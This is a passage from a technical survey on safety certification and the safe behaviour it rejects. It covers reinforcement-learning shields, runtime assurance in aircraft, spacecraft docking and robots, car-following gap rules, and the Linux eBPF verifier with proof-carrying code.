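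Heck and colleagues built such shields from records of an agent's behavior. Their program starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then adds the agent's recorded choices one by one. It keeps each addition only if the worst agent that the shield would then permit stays within the limit. The table gives results for agents that pursue reward and ignore safety, with a 20% limit on the probability of failure.

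| Environment | Failure probability without a shield | Actions allowed by the zero-risk shield | Actions allowed without memory | Actions allowed with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 12.5% | 2.0% | 73.5% | 96.8% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 77.1% | 92.4% | 90.8% |
| Drone delivery, smaller | 24.0% | 20.7% | 23.9% | 65.6% |
| Drone delivery, larger | 91.2% | 16.0% | 16.0% | 74.3% |

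In the corridor, the unshielded agent already stayed within the limit, so every refusal was a false rejection. The zero-risk shield refused 98% of the agent's actions, and the shield with memory refused about 3%. Memory also made a large difference in the drone tasks, but power management did not need it, and the simpler shield allowed slightly more there.

The gains depend on the limit. With a 5% limit in the smaller drone task, the shield with memory allowed 25.9% of the actions, only about five percentage points more than the zero-risk shield did. The figures also measure only the share of actions allowed, not how much reward each shield preserved.

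A team without records can build the shield while the agent runs. The shield blocks a new choice the first time the agent proposes it, checks it after the episode and may allow it from the next episode on. Heck and colleagues prove that allowing it immediately could break the overall limit, even if the shield passes the safety check after every update. In the smaller drone task, under the 20% limit, the shield built while the agent ran allowed 53.8% of the actions, and the one built from records allowed 65.6%.

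### Shields learned from data

Heck and colleagues assume that the designer knows every probability in the environment. When the designer has to estimate the probabilities from data, a safe action may look risky because the agent has rarely tried it.

In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) carry out the backward removal with estimated probabilities. For each state, their program estimates the probability that the best available actions will keep the system in the current set for a fixed number of steps, then subtracts a margin for uncertainty. It removes the states whose result is below the required probability and repeats until there are none left to remove. The final set must then pass a check on independent data, because it may look safe on the original data by luck.

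They tested the shield on a version of MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to build enough speed to climb a hill. Each of two learning algorithms ran 30 times with the shield and 30 times without it. For each algorithm, all 30 runs with the shield had no unsafe steps, compared with 9 of the 30 without it.

The effect on usefulness was mixed. The number of runs that ever reached the top rose from 23 to 28 with the DQN algorithm but fell from 23 to 20 with SARSA. The researchers attribute the fall to the shield's conservative restrictions near the edge of the safe set, where the car has to go to gain momentum. With only 30 runs each, either difference could be due to chance.

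In *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025), the specification is instead a limit on the average cost of an episode, and the agent keeps track of how much of the limit remains. When the agent's plan would exceed the limit, the shield mixes in the safest known action with just enough probability to bring the average back down. An agent can thus take a risky action half the time, where a classical shield would forbid it altogether.

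The shield relies on a learned estimate of the lowest cost that can follow each action. If that estimate is wrong by at most Δ, the average cost can exceed the limit by up to 2Δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight given to the next step's cost relative to the present step's. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 allows an excess of 2. The limits in the experiments were 5 and 10, so small errors can matter.

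Hamel-De le Court and colleagues ran the method three times on each of six Safety Gymnasium tasks. It stayed within the cost limit on four tasks, except for a few early steps on two of them. On the other two, which involve driving to a goal around hazards, its average cost stayed below the limit, but the spread between runs extended above it. It also earned less reward on these two tasks than two methods that broke the limit. The only method that always stayed within the limit earned almost no reward.

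*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) separates fairly well what is lost by requiring safety from what is lost by requiring certification. The agent knows which states can follow each action but not how likely they are. The shield keeps a range for each probability, narrows the ranges as data arrive, and plans for the worst case within them. If the chance of failure lies between 10% and 30% and the threshold is 20%, this cautious shield blocks the action.

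One of the paper's tasks rewards an agent for visiting checkpoints close to a gravity well without falling in. Without a shield, the trained agent earned an average reward of 30.35, but 99.2% of its episodes were unsafe. With a shield computed from the true probabilities, it earned 19.86 and 4.5% of its episodes were unsafe. With the learned shield, it earned 8.27 and about 4% were unsafe.

Avoiding danger therefore lowered the reward by about 10.5 points, and not knowing the probabilities lowered it by another 11.6. A little more than half of the lost reward was due to certification. The split is approximate because the figures come from the policies the learning algorithm found in 100 repetitions, not the best possible policies, and because neither shield prevented every unsafe episode.

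The loss also depends on how many steps ahead the shield looks. In the gravity task, the learned shield gave these results:

| Steps of lookahead | Average reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% |

The agent with the learned shield earned almost as much reward as the agent with the exact shield, but only with nearly three times as many unsafe episodes.

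In another task, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the shield allowed the dangerous road, and the agent earned a reward of 9.57, but 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe. With a lookahead of 100 steps, the shield blocked that road, the reward fell to 5.12, and no episodes were unsafe. Almost all of the lost reward came from avoiding a real danger.

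### What a learner never discovers

More data can narrow the estimates only if the agent is allowed to collect it. An agent that is allowed to try only actions already proved safe can miss other safe actions, however long it trains.

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues published in 2015, looks for the best value of a setting, such as a control on a machine, without testing any unsafe values. It starts from a value known to be safe and uses each test to calculate which nearby values must also be safe.

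Suppose turning a dial by one unit changes the safety margin by at most 1, and a margin below zero is unsafe. If the margin measured at 2 is 1.5, every setting from 0.5 to 3.5 is certified safe. If the margin measured at 3.5 is 0.4, the certified range extends to 3.9. If the true margin reaches zero at 4 and becomes positive again only above 6, further tests can extend the range closer to 4 but never past it. The best setting may be 8, which is safe, but SafeOpt will never try it. Its guarantee therefore covers only the best setting it can reach from its starting point through a series of certified steps.

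Permitted testing cannot reduce the loss at 8, which results from requiring certification. Reducing it would take evidence from another source, such as a physical model of the machine or a second setting known to be safe.

The problem is harder in a Markov decision process, because the agent has to reach a state to learn about it and may be unable to come back. In 2012, Moldovan and Abbeel proposed that an agent should explore only where it can return with high probability. Suppose a robot following this rule finds a door that might lock behind it, and can learn whether the door opens from the inside only by going in. The robot stays out, even if the door never locks and the room contains the best charging station in the building.

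In Brorholt and colleagues' standard method, the agent picks a random action 5% of the time, ignoring the shield. They compared this with a version in which the random actions also had to pass the shield. In three of the five tasks, this restriction had no significant effect on reward. In the other two, the restricted agent missed better routes because it stopped trying new actions once it had one route that the shield allowed.

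The standard method finds those routes by letting the agent take unapproved actions, so the agent can fail while it explores. The agent can also settle too early. In one of the two tasks, it has to get past a predator to reach a goal. The final reward was about −10.7 when the shield was updated every 250 episodes, −10.5 with updates every 500, and 5.3 with updates every 1,000. But frequent updates did better in a task with several goals and scattered holes, and no interval was best everywhere.

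A cautious shield can make the final policy less safe. In a task where an aircraft must avoid another plane, the agent found an imperfect route early and used it often. The estimates for that route became precise while those for untried routes stayed uncertain, so the shield rated the familiar route as safer. It then kept the agent on that route, though an unexplored one might have been safer.

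## Runtime assurance in aircraft, cars and robots

A fighter aircraft or a car in traffic has too many states for anyone to compute a shield by working backwards from every possible failure. Engineers therefore certify only that a simple, trusted controller could still rescue the machine, and they let the main controller act freely as long as that is true. They call this approach *runtime assurance*.

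### Certifying that recovery is still possible

The classic design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s. Sha set out the general idea in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

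One algorithm is the main controller, which may be a neural network that nobody can verify. The other is the *fallback controller*, which is simple enough to verify but usually does the job less well. A checker, which control engineers often call a monitor or decision module, chooses between them at every step:

1. The main controller proposes an action.
2. The checker predicts the state that the action would lead to.
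3. If the fallback controller could keep the machine safe from that state onwards, the action runs.
4. Otherwise the fallback controller takes over.

The certificate shows only that the machine can still recover after the action, not that the action is sensible or that the main controller would ever have turned away from danger by itself.

Suppose a drone flies straight at a wall at 10 m/s, and its fallback controller can brake at 5 m/s². Stopping takes 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 meters, so the main controller may keep flying at the wall until just over 10 meters remain. Approving the main controller before takeoff would require a proof that it turns in time from every position it might reach. Simplex requires only a proof about the fallback controller and a quick check of the current state, so it can allow much flying that no one could have certified in advance.

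The quality of the fallback controller determines how much useful behavior is lost. If the drone's fallback controller could brake at only 2.5 m/s², it would take over 20 meters from an obstacle, even if the drone could safely swerve at 6 meters. A given fallback controller can recover from only some of the states in the largest safe set, and keeping the machine out of the rest causes false rejections. A more capable controller causes fewer false rejections but is harder to verify.

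### Simulated recoveries and small corrections

A checker can establish that recovery is possible in two ways, which Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) call explicit and implicit in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. An explicit checker looks up whether the next state lies in a region that engineers worked out beforehand. An implicit checker simulates the fallback controller from the next state, as does the rollout-based filter that Oh and colleagues tested. The lookup is faster, but the region is hard to define without making it too small. Simulation avoids that problem but requires more computation at every step.

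*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops the requirement to verify the fallback controller in advance. The fallback controller supplies a recovery plan to follow the main controller's next action, and the checker tests the action and the plan together. If they pass, the machine takes the action and stores the plan; otherwise, it carries out the last plan that passed. The fallback controller can then be a neural network too, because a plan that fails the check never runs. In one case study, simulated groups of F-16s with neural network controllers provably avoided collisions, even though the controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands. The checker can still reject a safe action, however, if the fallback controller fails to find a recovery plan that exists.

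Simplex replaces the main controller's action completely. A *control barrier function* allows a smaller correction. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and the filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh

for some positive number α. The margin h may shrink, but only in proportion to what is left of it, so it never falls below zero. Among all the actions that satisfy this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the action the main controller proposed.

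For the drone, let h be the distance to the wall. The condition then limits its speed to α times that distance. With α = 0.5 per second, the limit is 10 m/s at 20 meters and 5 m/s at 10 meters. If the main controller commands 12 m/s at 20 meters, the filter reduces it to 10 m/s. Simplex would allow 12 m/s until the drone was 14.4 meters from the wall, then brake as hard as possible.

The barrier function gives a smoother flight but blocks more actions. At 20 meters, the drone could brake in time even from 14 m/s. Raising α loosens the limit, but the drone must then brake harder to stay within it, and above some value of α its brakes aren't strong enough.

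### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The US Air Force has used runtime assurance on its F-16 fighters since September 2014, with the pilot as the main controller. Pilots who become disoriented or lose consciousness in hard turns sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground, and Air Force Magazine attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) contains an implicit checker. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) explains that the system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g. It also scans a digital map of the terrain ahead, divides it into strips and keeps the highest point in each. If the predicted path touches the profile formed by these points, the system takes control,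 performs the maneuver and returns control to the pilot.

Its designers ranked three requirements:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere with the pilot's mission.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

When two requirements conflict, the higher-ranked one takes priority. If a pull-up might damage the aircraft or stop the pilot from carrying out the mission, Auto GCAS goes inactive and leaves the pilot in control, even though this means it will fail to prevent some crashes. Certificate-only acceptance has the opposite default and blocks any action whose safety is in doubt.

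Experience with earlier safety systems explains the ranking. Amy Burns, who managed the program at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that the F-16 had already received six warning systems. They often sounded too early, so pilots ignored them or switched them off, and the accident rate per flight hour did not change. Pilots can switch off Auto GCAS too. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction*, which documents an open version of the system, adds that unwanted pull-ups could distract or disorient a pilot.

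The designers therefore had to learn how late a pull-up must come for pilots not to find it a nuisance. They measured this by the time left before a recovery would be too late, because the height needed to recover varies greatly with speed and dive angle. An F-16 in a vertical dive at 250 m/s needs more than a kilometer of height to pull out at 5 g. A fixed minimum altitude that covered this dive would also forbid ordinary low flying.

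*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes the flights that set the limit. Pilots flew at the terrain from different angles and pulled up when they reached their own comfort threshold. They then rated their anxiety so that the researchers could tell whether each pilot had pulled up earlier or later than intended. The test plan in *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP* (Skoog, 2009) begins with at least four seconds to spare and works down through three and two seconds to 1.5, but testing stops sooner if the crew becomes uncomfortable.

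According to Burns, pilots did not want to go below about 1.5 seconds. Her team set the system to act with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds remaining. By then a conscious pilot would normally have pulled up, so the intervention prevents almost nothing the pilot wanted to do.

Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® AI and Autonomy* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and states that the system can prevent 98% of crashes of this kind. The 98% figure is an estimate of the design's capability based on past accidents, but Lyons and colleagues warn that some pilots may fly more aggressively because they expect the system to save them.

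They also interviewed 15 test pilots, whose trust in the system depended above all on the absence of false alarms. But they don't count unwanted pull-ups in operational service, the closest equivalent to a false-rejection rate. The evidence that the system interferes little with pilots' flying comes from how its designers chose the threshold and from the test pilots' opinions.

Relying on a single recovery maneuver also limits where the method works. Pulling up to avoid the ground could cause a collision with another aircraft, so the laboratory's system for avoiding midair collisions chooses among nine maneuvers. A heavily loaded transport plane might be unable to climb over a mountain and need to turn away instead. A checker limited to the pull-up would have to intervene far earlier in such a plane, or would fail to save it.

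### Controllers that learn under runtime assurance

Pilots learn to fly without Auto GCAS and only later fly with it as a last resort. If a neural network instead trains with runtime assurance from the first step, it can learn to depend on the system's corrections.

Hamilton and colleagues measured this by training 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. In the docking tasks, a small craft starts 100 to 150 meters from another and must come within 20 meters at no more than 0.2 m/s. Runtime assurance enforces a speed limit that falls as the craft gets closer. The researchers varied the type of assurance, the learning algorithm and what the agent learned from an intervention, using ten random seeds for each combination. They tested each trained agent 100 times with runtime assurance on and 100 times with it off.

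The table shows two-dimensional docking with explicit Simplex and PPO, a common learning algorithm. The reward includes penalties for interventions and for speeding, even for agents that trained without them.

| Training method | Reward, assurance on | Reward, assurance off | Docked, assurance on | Docked, assurance off | Interventions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assurance, no penalty | −25.5 | −19.6 | 59.6% | 47.4% | 269 |
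| No assurance, penalty for violations | 1.7 | 1.7 | 67.2% | 68.3% | 1.0 |
| Assurance, no penalty | −22.5 | −18.3 | 85.3% | 83.2% | 242 |
| Assurance, penalty for interventions | 2.1 | 2.1 | 88.2% | 89.2% | 1.1 |
| Assurance, agent learns from the corrected action | −38.8 | −22.7 | 0% | 0% | 371 |

Assurance with a penalty did best in this task, so enforcing safety during training did not reduce performance here, though it did in some other cases. Across the whole study, agents trained without assurance but with a penalty for violations performed well most consistently. With soft actor-critic, agents in this task almost never docked under any method.

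The agents trained with assurance but no penalty were nearly as successful at docking, but the fallback controller overrode them on 242 of the 349 steps in an average episode. With the assurance off, they still docked 83% of the time but broke the speed limit on about two thirds of their steps.

Such agents cause the repeated switching between controllers that Oh and colleagues describe. This switching wears out machinery and wastes time. A designer can prevent it by returning control only once the machine is well inside the safe region, but the less capable fallback controller then runs for longer. Penalizing interventions during training avoids this tradeoff, and in the docking task it reduced interventions from 242 per episode to about one.

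Some agents became more heavily dependent on the runtime assurance. Agents trained with implicit Simplex and no penalty docked in 92% of two-dimensional tests with the assurance on and 34% with it off. The penalty narrowed the gap to 73% and 46%. In three dimensions, agents trained with the penalty did equally well with the assurance on or off. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that dependence is always a risk and that which agents develop it depends largely on the random seed.

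Dependence on runtime assurance matters less if the assurance always stays on, and may even make the controller more useful. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), agents controlling a simulated pendulum, cart-pole or quadrotor also chose how long to wait before sending the next command. Agents with runtime assurance could wait 27% to 84% longer between commands than agents without it. Removing the override and its penalty also made the cart-pole and quadrotor stray much further from their targets.

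AI agents now fly real fighters as well. Lockheed Martin (2026) reported in August that one had used live sensor data to fly the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, into position to intercept a T-38 jet. Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force's X-62A aircraft hosts Lockheed Martin's tactical AI* describes another agent that flew the same aircraft through more than 100 test points in a missile-evasion campaign. These results don't measure how much performance an assurance system would take away.

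### Robots that freeze in crowds

A robot in a crowd can't certify any path if it must prove that the path will stay clear. An F-16's checker can predict where the mountains will be in four seconds, but the robot can't predict where the people will be. If each person can walk in any direction at up to 1.5 m/s, after four seconds a person could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 6 meters, which covers 113 square meters. With one person per 10 square meters, about 11 people could reach any given spot in that time.

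*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the freezing robot problem. When a crowd becomes complicated enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops even though a usable path normally exists.

*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that the problem remains even if the robot knows each person's intended path exactly. If people walk towards it shoulder to shoulder, their paths leave no gap, but a human walker would keep going and expect them to make room. The robot tries to go around them, and in a cafeteria there may be no room to do that. In one run, a robot hit a wall while trying to get out of the way.

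The remedy is to predict everyone's movements together, including the robot's. The model starts with a separate probability for each path and multiplies them by an interaction factor:

p(all paths) ∝ ψ(all paths) × p(robot's path) × p(first person's path) × p(second person's path) × …

The factor ψ is close to 1 if everyone stays apart and close to 0 if any two come too near each other. The most probable combination may then have two people step aside and the robot pass between them. The robot follows its own part of that combination and recalculates as the people move.

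Trautman tested the method over 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall at busy times. In crowds of nearly one person per square meter, a version that also accounted for people changing destination performed about as well as human operators steering the robot remotely. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Another common type of planner, which mainly reacts to nearby obstacles, was inadequate above 0.55 people per square meter.

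These figures show that a robot can be both less useful and less safe when it is cautious about each person separately. But neither of the less successful planners was a certificate-only system, which would not have moved when it found no provably safe path.

The remedy gives up the proof because the robot enters a gap expecting that people will probably widen it, and someone looking at a phone may not. A fallback controller that stops the robot could restore a weaker guarantee, such as that the robot will be standing still if anyone touches it. A robot moving at 0.5 m/s that brakes at 1 m/s² stops in half a second and 12.5 centimeters. A person walking towards it covers 75 centimeters in that time, so the robot may move whenever the nearest person is more than about 90 centimeters away. It could cross a moderately busy hall under this rule, but at one person per square meter it would keep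 stopping.

### How far behind the next car

Cars can't be guaranteed absolute safety either. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, point out that a car surrounded by others on a highway can do nothing to ensure that none of them hits it. The only way to rule out that situation is to stay parked. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, therefore requires only that a car never cause a collision, and lets it assume that other drivers behave within reasonable limits.

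For a car following another in the same lane, the model assumes the worst case within those limits. The leader brakes as hard as the model allows. The follower speeds up throughout its response time and then brakes only as hard as it is guaranteed to be able to. The minimum safe gap is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the follower's greatest acceleration during that time, b_min is its guaranteed braking and b_max is the leader's hardest braking.

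Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the follower and 8 m/s² for the leader. The gap is then

15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.3 ≈ 79 meters.

A driver who follows the common two-second rule leaves a gap of 60 meters. If each car is 5 meters long, a lane carries about 1,660 cars an hour at that gap and 1,280 at the certified gap, or 23% fewer.

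The proof works by induction. As long as the gap is large enough, the following car may drive freely. When the gap becomes too small, the car must respond as the formula assumes, which either restores the gap or stops the car without a collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms with a computer-checked proof that the rule prevents collisions and is optimal along the direction of travel. No shorter gap would be safe under the same assumptions, so the amount of useful behavior lost depends entirely on how closely the assumptions match the actual cars.

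If the follower can brake no harder than the assumed 4 m/s², safety requires the extra 19 meters, because at a gap of 60 meters it would hit the stopped leader at about 12 m/s. But many cars can brake harder than that on a dry road. If the follower can brake at 6 m/s², a gap of 39 meters is enough, and the other 40 meters are required only because the car can't prove it brakes that hard. A car that could prove the condition of its brakes and the road could follow 40 meters closer, and the lane could carry about 2,450 cars an hour, well above the figure for a two-second gap.

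The leader's brakes are a harder problem, because the follower can't test them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a high value of b_max makes the model sounder but the driving more defensive. At the extreme, the follower must assume that every car ahead could stop instantly, which in the example would increase the gap to 135 meters and limit the lane to about 770 cars an hour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that regulators set these values, which would let society decide how far cars must allow for unlikely hard braking.

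A self-driving car that may change lanes only when no other driver has to adjust will block traffic on a busy road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this rule as too cautious, and their model lets the car rely on reasonable cooperation from other drivers.

*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* proposes putting simple, verified code around an unverified driving system to enforce these rules. The guarantee would still depend on working sensors and on other people's behavior, such as pedestrians not jumping into the road. People who know the rules could also force the car to pull over for no reason.

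## Proof-carrying code and the safe programs that verifiers reject

All of a program's instructions are available to a checker, so checking a program doesn't require predicting something like a pedestrian's next move. No checker can approve every safe program. For years, operating systems have checked programs before running them, and their developers have recorded safe programs that failed the check and the work it took to get them accepted.

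### The producer proves, the host checks

In 1997, George Necula described *proof-carrying code*, a method for running a program from an untrusted producer on someone else's computer, the host. It has four steps:

1. The host's owner publishes a safety policy. It sets out what a program may do, such as which memory it may read, and gives a procedure for turning any program into a logical formula. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
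2. The producer writes a program, works out its formula, proves the formula and sends the program and the proof together.
3. The host works out the formula again from the program it received, then checks that the proof establishes that formula.
4. If the check succeeds, the program runs at full speed without further checks.

Suppose a program reads entry i of a table with ten entries, numbered from 0. The formula then requires 0 ≤ i < 10 at the read. The proof takes a line or two if the program has just tested that i is in this range. If i comes from a long calculation, the producer may need days to find a proof, but the host still only has to check it.

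An attacker cannot get unsafe code accepted by altering the program in transit. The altered program has a different formula, so the old proof normally fails. If the proof is still valid for the new formula, the altered program is safe too.

Necula and Peter Lee had already tried proof-carrying code in 1996 on packet filters, small programs that run inside the operating system and pick out network traffic. Under this scheme, the host refuses a safe program only if the producer can't find a proof, the policy's logic can't express one, or the proof is too long to send and check.

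### How the Linux verifier follows a value

The largest deployed relative of proof-carrying code is Linux's eBPF, named after the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), which requires no proof from the program's producer. It lets administrators load small programs into the kernel to filter traffic, balance loads, record system activity or schedule the processor. A mistake inside the kernel can crash the whole machine, so the kernel's *eBPF verifier* analyzes each program before it runs.

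*The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) explains that the verifier runs when someone loads a program. One pass checks the order in which instructions can run, and another follows every path through the program symbolically. If the program passes, the kernel translates it into machine code and can attach it to an event such as the arrival of a packet. Among other things, the verifier must show that the program stops, releases whatever it acquires and touches only memory it is allowed to use. It must both find and check the argument that the program is safe, and do so quickly.

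Much of the verifier's work is tracking which values each register, a slot for one number, can hold. Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues, in *Comparing the Precision of Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier*, describe five records that the verifier keeps for each register. Four are ranges, one signed and one unsigned for the full 64 bits, and the same pair for the lower 32 bits. The fifth lists which individual bits are known.

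Suppose a program keeps only the lowest two bits of a number and uses the result to pick a byte from a 4-byte array. The result can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3, so the access is safe. But if the verifier used a crude rule that put the result between 0 and 8, it would have to reject the program.

Good rules for calculating the range of values an operation can produce are hard to write. Suppose a program combines a number from 142 to 145 with one from 13 to 15, keeping only the bits that are 1 in both. The possible results are 0, 1, 12, 13, 14 and 15. A rule that tried only the ends of the two ranges would give 1 to 14, which leaves out 0 and 15 and would make the verifier unsound. The smallest correct range is 0 to 15, which includes ten values that can never occur.

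Shachnai and colleagues also found that the verifier discarded all its information about a multiplication when the inputs were negative. They wrote a new rule, proved that it was more precise, and got it into Linux.

The verifier follows both paths separately at each branch. This keeps its ranges tight but can take a long time, since 20 independent branches in a row create about a million paths. The verifier therefore skips situations that earlier analysis already covers, and it sets strict limits on the number of instructions, nested calls and loop repetitions. It rejects any program that exceeds these limits, even if the program is safe.

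### Two writes that always end by byte 800

The verifier's ranges describe one register at a time, so they can't express how two registers are related. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) shows how this leads the verifier to reject a safe program.

The program records two stack traces, which are lists of the functions running at a given moment, and packs them into an 800-byte buffer. The first write may use up to 800 bytes, and it returns the number of bytes it used, u. If u is negative, meaning that the write failed, the program stops. Otherwise the second write starts at byte u and may use up to 800 − u bytes. The space reserved for it therefore ends at

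u + (800 − u) = 800,

whatever u is.

The verifier correctly calculates that the start and the length each lie between 0 and 800. Adding these ranges gives an end between 0 and 1,600, so the verifier rejects the program because it might write past the buffer. The end can't actually reach 1,600, because the start and the length would both have to be 800, and the length is 0 when the start is 800.

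A developer could make the program pass verification by doubling the buffer to 1,600 bytes, which wastes memory, or by giving each trace a fixed 400 bytes. The 400-byte limit would cut off a 600-byte trace even when the other trace needed only 100.

A short proof can rescue the original program. Let t be the end of the second write. The rejection is justified only if some value of u satisfies

0 ≤ u ≤ 800 and t > 800.

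The proof shows that none does, in 33 steps that take up 852 bytes:

1. Twenty of the steps show that the second write really starts at u. They are needed because the program converts u from 32 bits to 64 to calculate an address, and the verifier's check converts it back.
2. A rule for simplifying sums shows that u + (800 − u) is 800, so t = 800.
3. Since 800 is not greater than 800, t > 800 is false.
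4. The proof then assumes the condition above, which includes t > 800, and reaches a contradiction.

The kernel only has to check that each step of this proof follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. It then corrects its estimate of where the write ends and continues the analysis.

### What developers gave up

For *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025), Jia, Qin and colleagues searched the histories of three popular eBPF projects, Cilium, Aya and Katran, for changes that developers had made to satisfy the verifier. They found 72 such changes and confirmed that the original program was safe in every case.

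| What the developers did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Split or simplified a program that exceeded the verifier's limits | 27 |
| Changed the source so that the compiler produced code the verifier could follow | 22 |
| Rearranged code to help the verifier keep track of values | 15 |
| Avoided a bug in the verifier | 9 |
| Rewrote standard functions | 1 |

The cases add up to 74, apparently because the table includes two issues from other projects.

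The most common reason for rework was size. One of the two extra issues concerns BMC, a cache that speeds up Memcached, which keeps frequently requested data in memory. BMC answers requests inside the kernel and should need only two eBPF programs, one for incoming traffic and one for outgoing. To stay within the verifier's limits, its developers split it into seven, which slows the cache because the programs pass data to one another through shared tables. The developers also had to cap the size of the data BMC could handle, because looping over longer packets exceeded the limits. Linux has since raised the limit, so BMC might need fewer programs today.

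In the second category, the source code was fine, but the compiler produced instructions that the verifier analyzed incorrectly. In one Cilium program, the compiler copied a packet's address with a 32-bit instruction, so the verifier treated the address as an ordinary number and rejected the program for using a number to access memory. The developers rewrote that line in assembly language so that the compiler wouldn't change it. Jia and colleagues add that many eBPF programs pass the verifier only at one of the compiler's optimization settings.

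Developers may have to repeat this work because different kernel versions contain different verifier bugs. Cilium's developers once reworked a correct memory access because the fix for a known bug had not reached every version. New kernels also break existing BPF programs, as Alden (2025) reports in *In search of a stable BPF verifier*.

In these cases, developers usually found a version that did the same job and passed, so they mostly lost the time spent finding it. BMC also lost some speed and the ability to handle larger data. Project histories can't show the programs that developers abandoned or never attempted, and those losses could be larger. They also don't show how many safe programs passed at the first attempt, so they can't be used to calculate a false-rejection rate.

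Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026) come closer to one in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*. They reproduced 235 rejections from online questions, bug reports, code fixes and the kernel's tests. They attribute 191 of these to bugs in the program. In the other 44 (19%), the program's source code was correct. Of those, 18 needed a fix in the compiler, 14 in the environment and 12 in the verifier.

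Most of these rejections therefore look deserved, but 19% may understate the share of false rejections. Zheng and colleagues sorted the cases by where developers made the repair, and developers often repair a false rejection by changing the source of a safe program, as they did in Cilium. The sample also represents everyday use poorly, since people don't report every rejection and kernel developers write some tests to fail.

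Language models can now do some of the rework. Zheng and colleagues gave three models 75 rejected programs to repair, and counted a repair only if the new version passed both the verifier and tests of the program's behavior. Qwen3.6 27B repaired 22 on its first attempt using the verifier's error log. The log shows where verification stopped, which may be far from where the verifier lost information needed to prove the program safe. When the researchers replaced the log with a report identifying that earlier point, the same model repaired 38 on its first attempt and 44 with one retry. The study did not include the leading commercial models, which would probably have repaired more.

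### Asking for a proof only when the verifier is stuck

Making the verifier more precise would save developers from rewriting safe programs, but it would also make the verifier slower and more complicated. One program that Sun examined tests whether a value is 6 and later tests the same value again. The verifier doesn't record that the first test failed, so it follows an impossible path on which the second succeeds and finds an error there. It could record the result of the first test, but it would then have more situations to explore in every program with such tests.

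*A proof-carrying approach to building correct and flexible BPF verifiers* (Nelson, Wang and Torlak, 2021) proposed returning to Necula's arrangement, in which applications supply proofs and the kernel checks them. However, proving everything about a program can require a lot of resources. According to Cai and colleagues, ExoBPF, a project that tried this for eBPF, ended after its proofs turned out to be very large.

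The eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF) requires a proof only where the ordinary analysis fails. Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, describes how the kernel and an outside program divide the work:

1. The verifier analyzes the program as usual until it reaches a check that it can't pass.
2. It goes back over the instructions that led there and records the exact calculation, without replacing values by ranges.
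3. It turns this record into a condition like the one in the 800-byte example and sends it out of the kernel.
4. An ordinary program outside the kernel runs a solver, which searches for a proof and returns it.
5. The kernel checks the proof, then continues with a tighter range or drops a path that the proof has shown to be impossible.

Solvers of this kind have more than 500,000 lines of code, and the checker has about 5,000. The kernel does not have to trust the solver, because a wrong proof should fail the check.

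With the framework, the kernel accepted 403 of 512 previously rejected programs, or 79%. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the largest took up to about three seconds to check. Cai and colleagues later found that 98.6% of the proofs take 12 to 13 millionths of a second to check.

A short program can need a long proof. In one of Sun's examples, a nine-instruction program copies a number's sign bit into all 32 positions, which gives either 0 or −1. It then keeps only the bits that are also set in −134, so the result is either 0 or −134. A later branch runs only if the result is −136, so it never runs. The verifier follows it anyway because it treats each unknown bit as independent of the others. The proof that the branch can never run has 715 steps and is about 17 kilobytes long.

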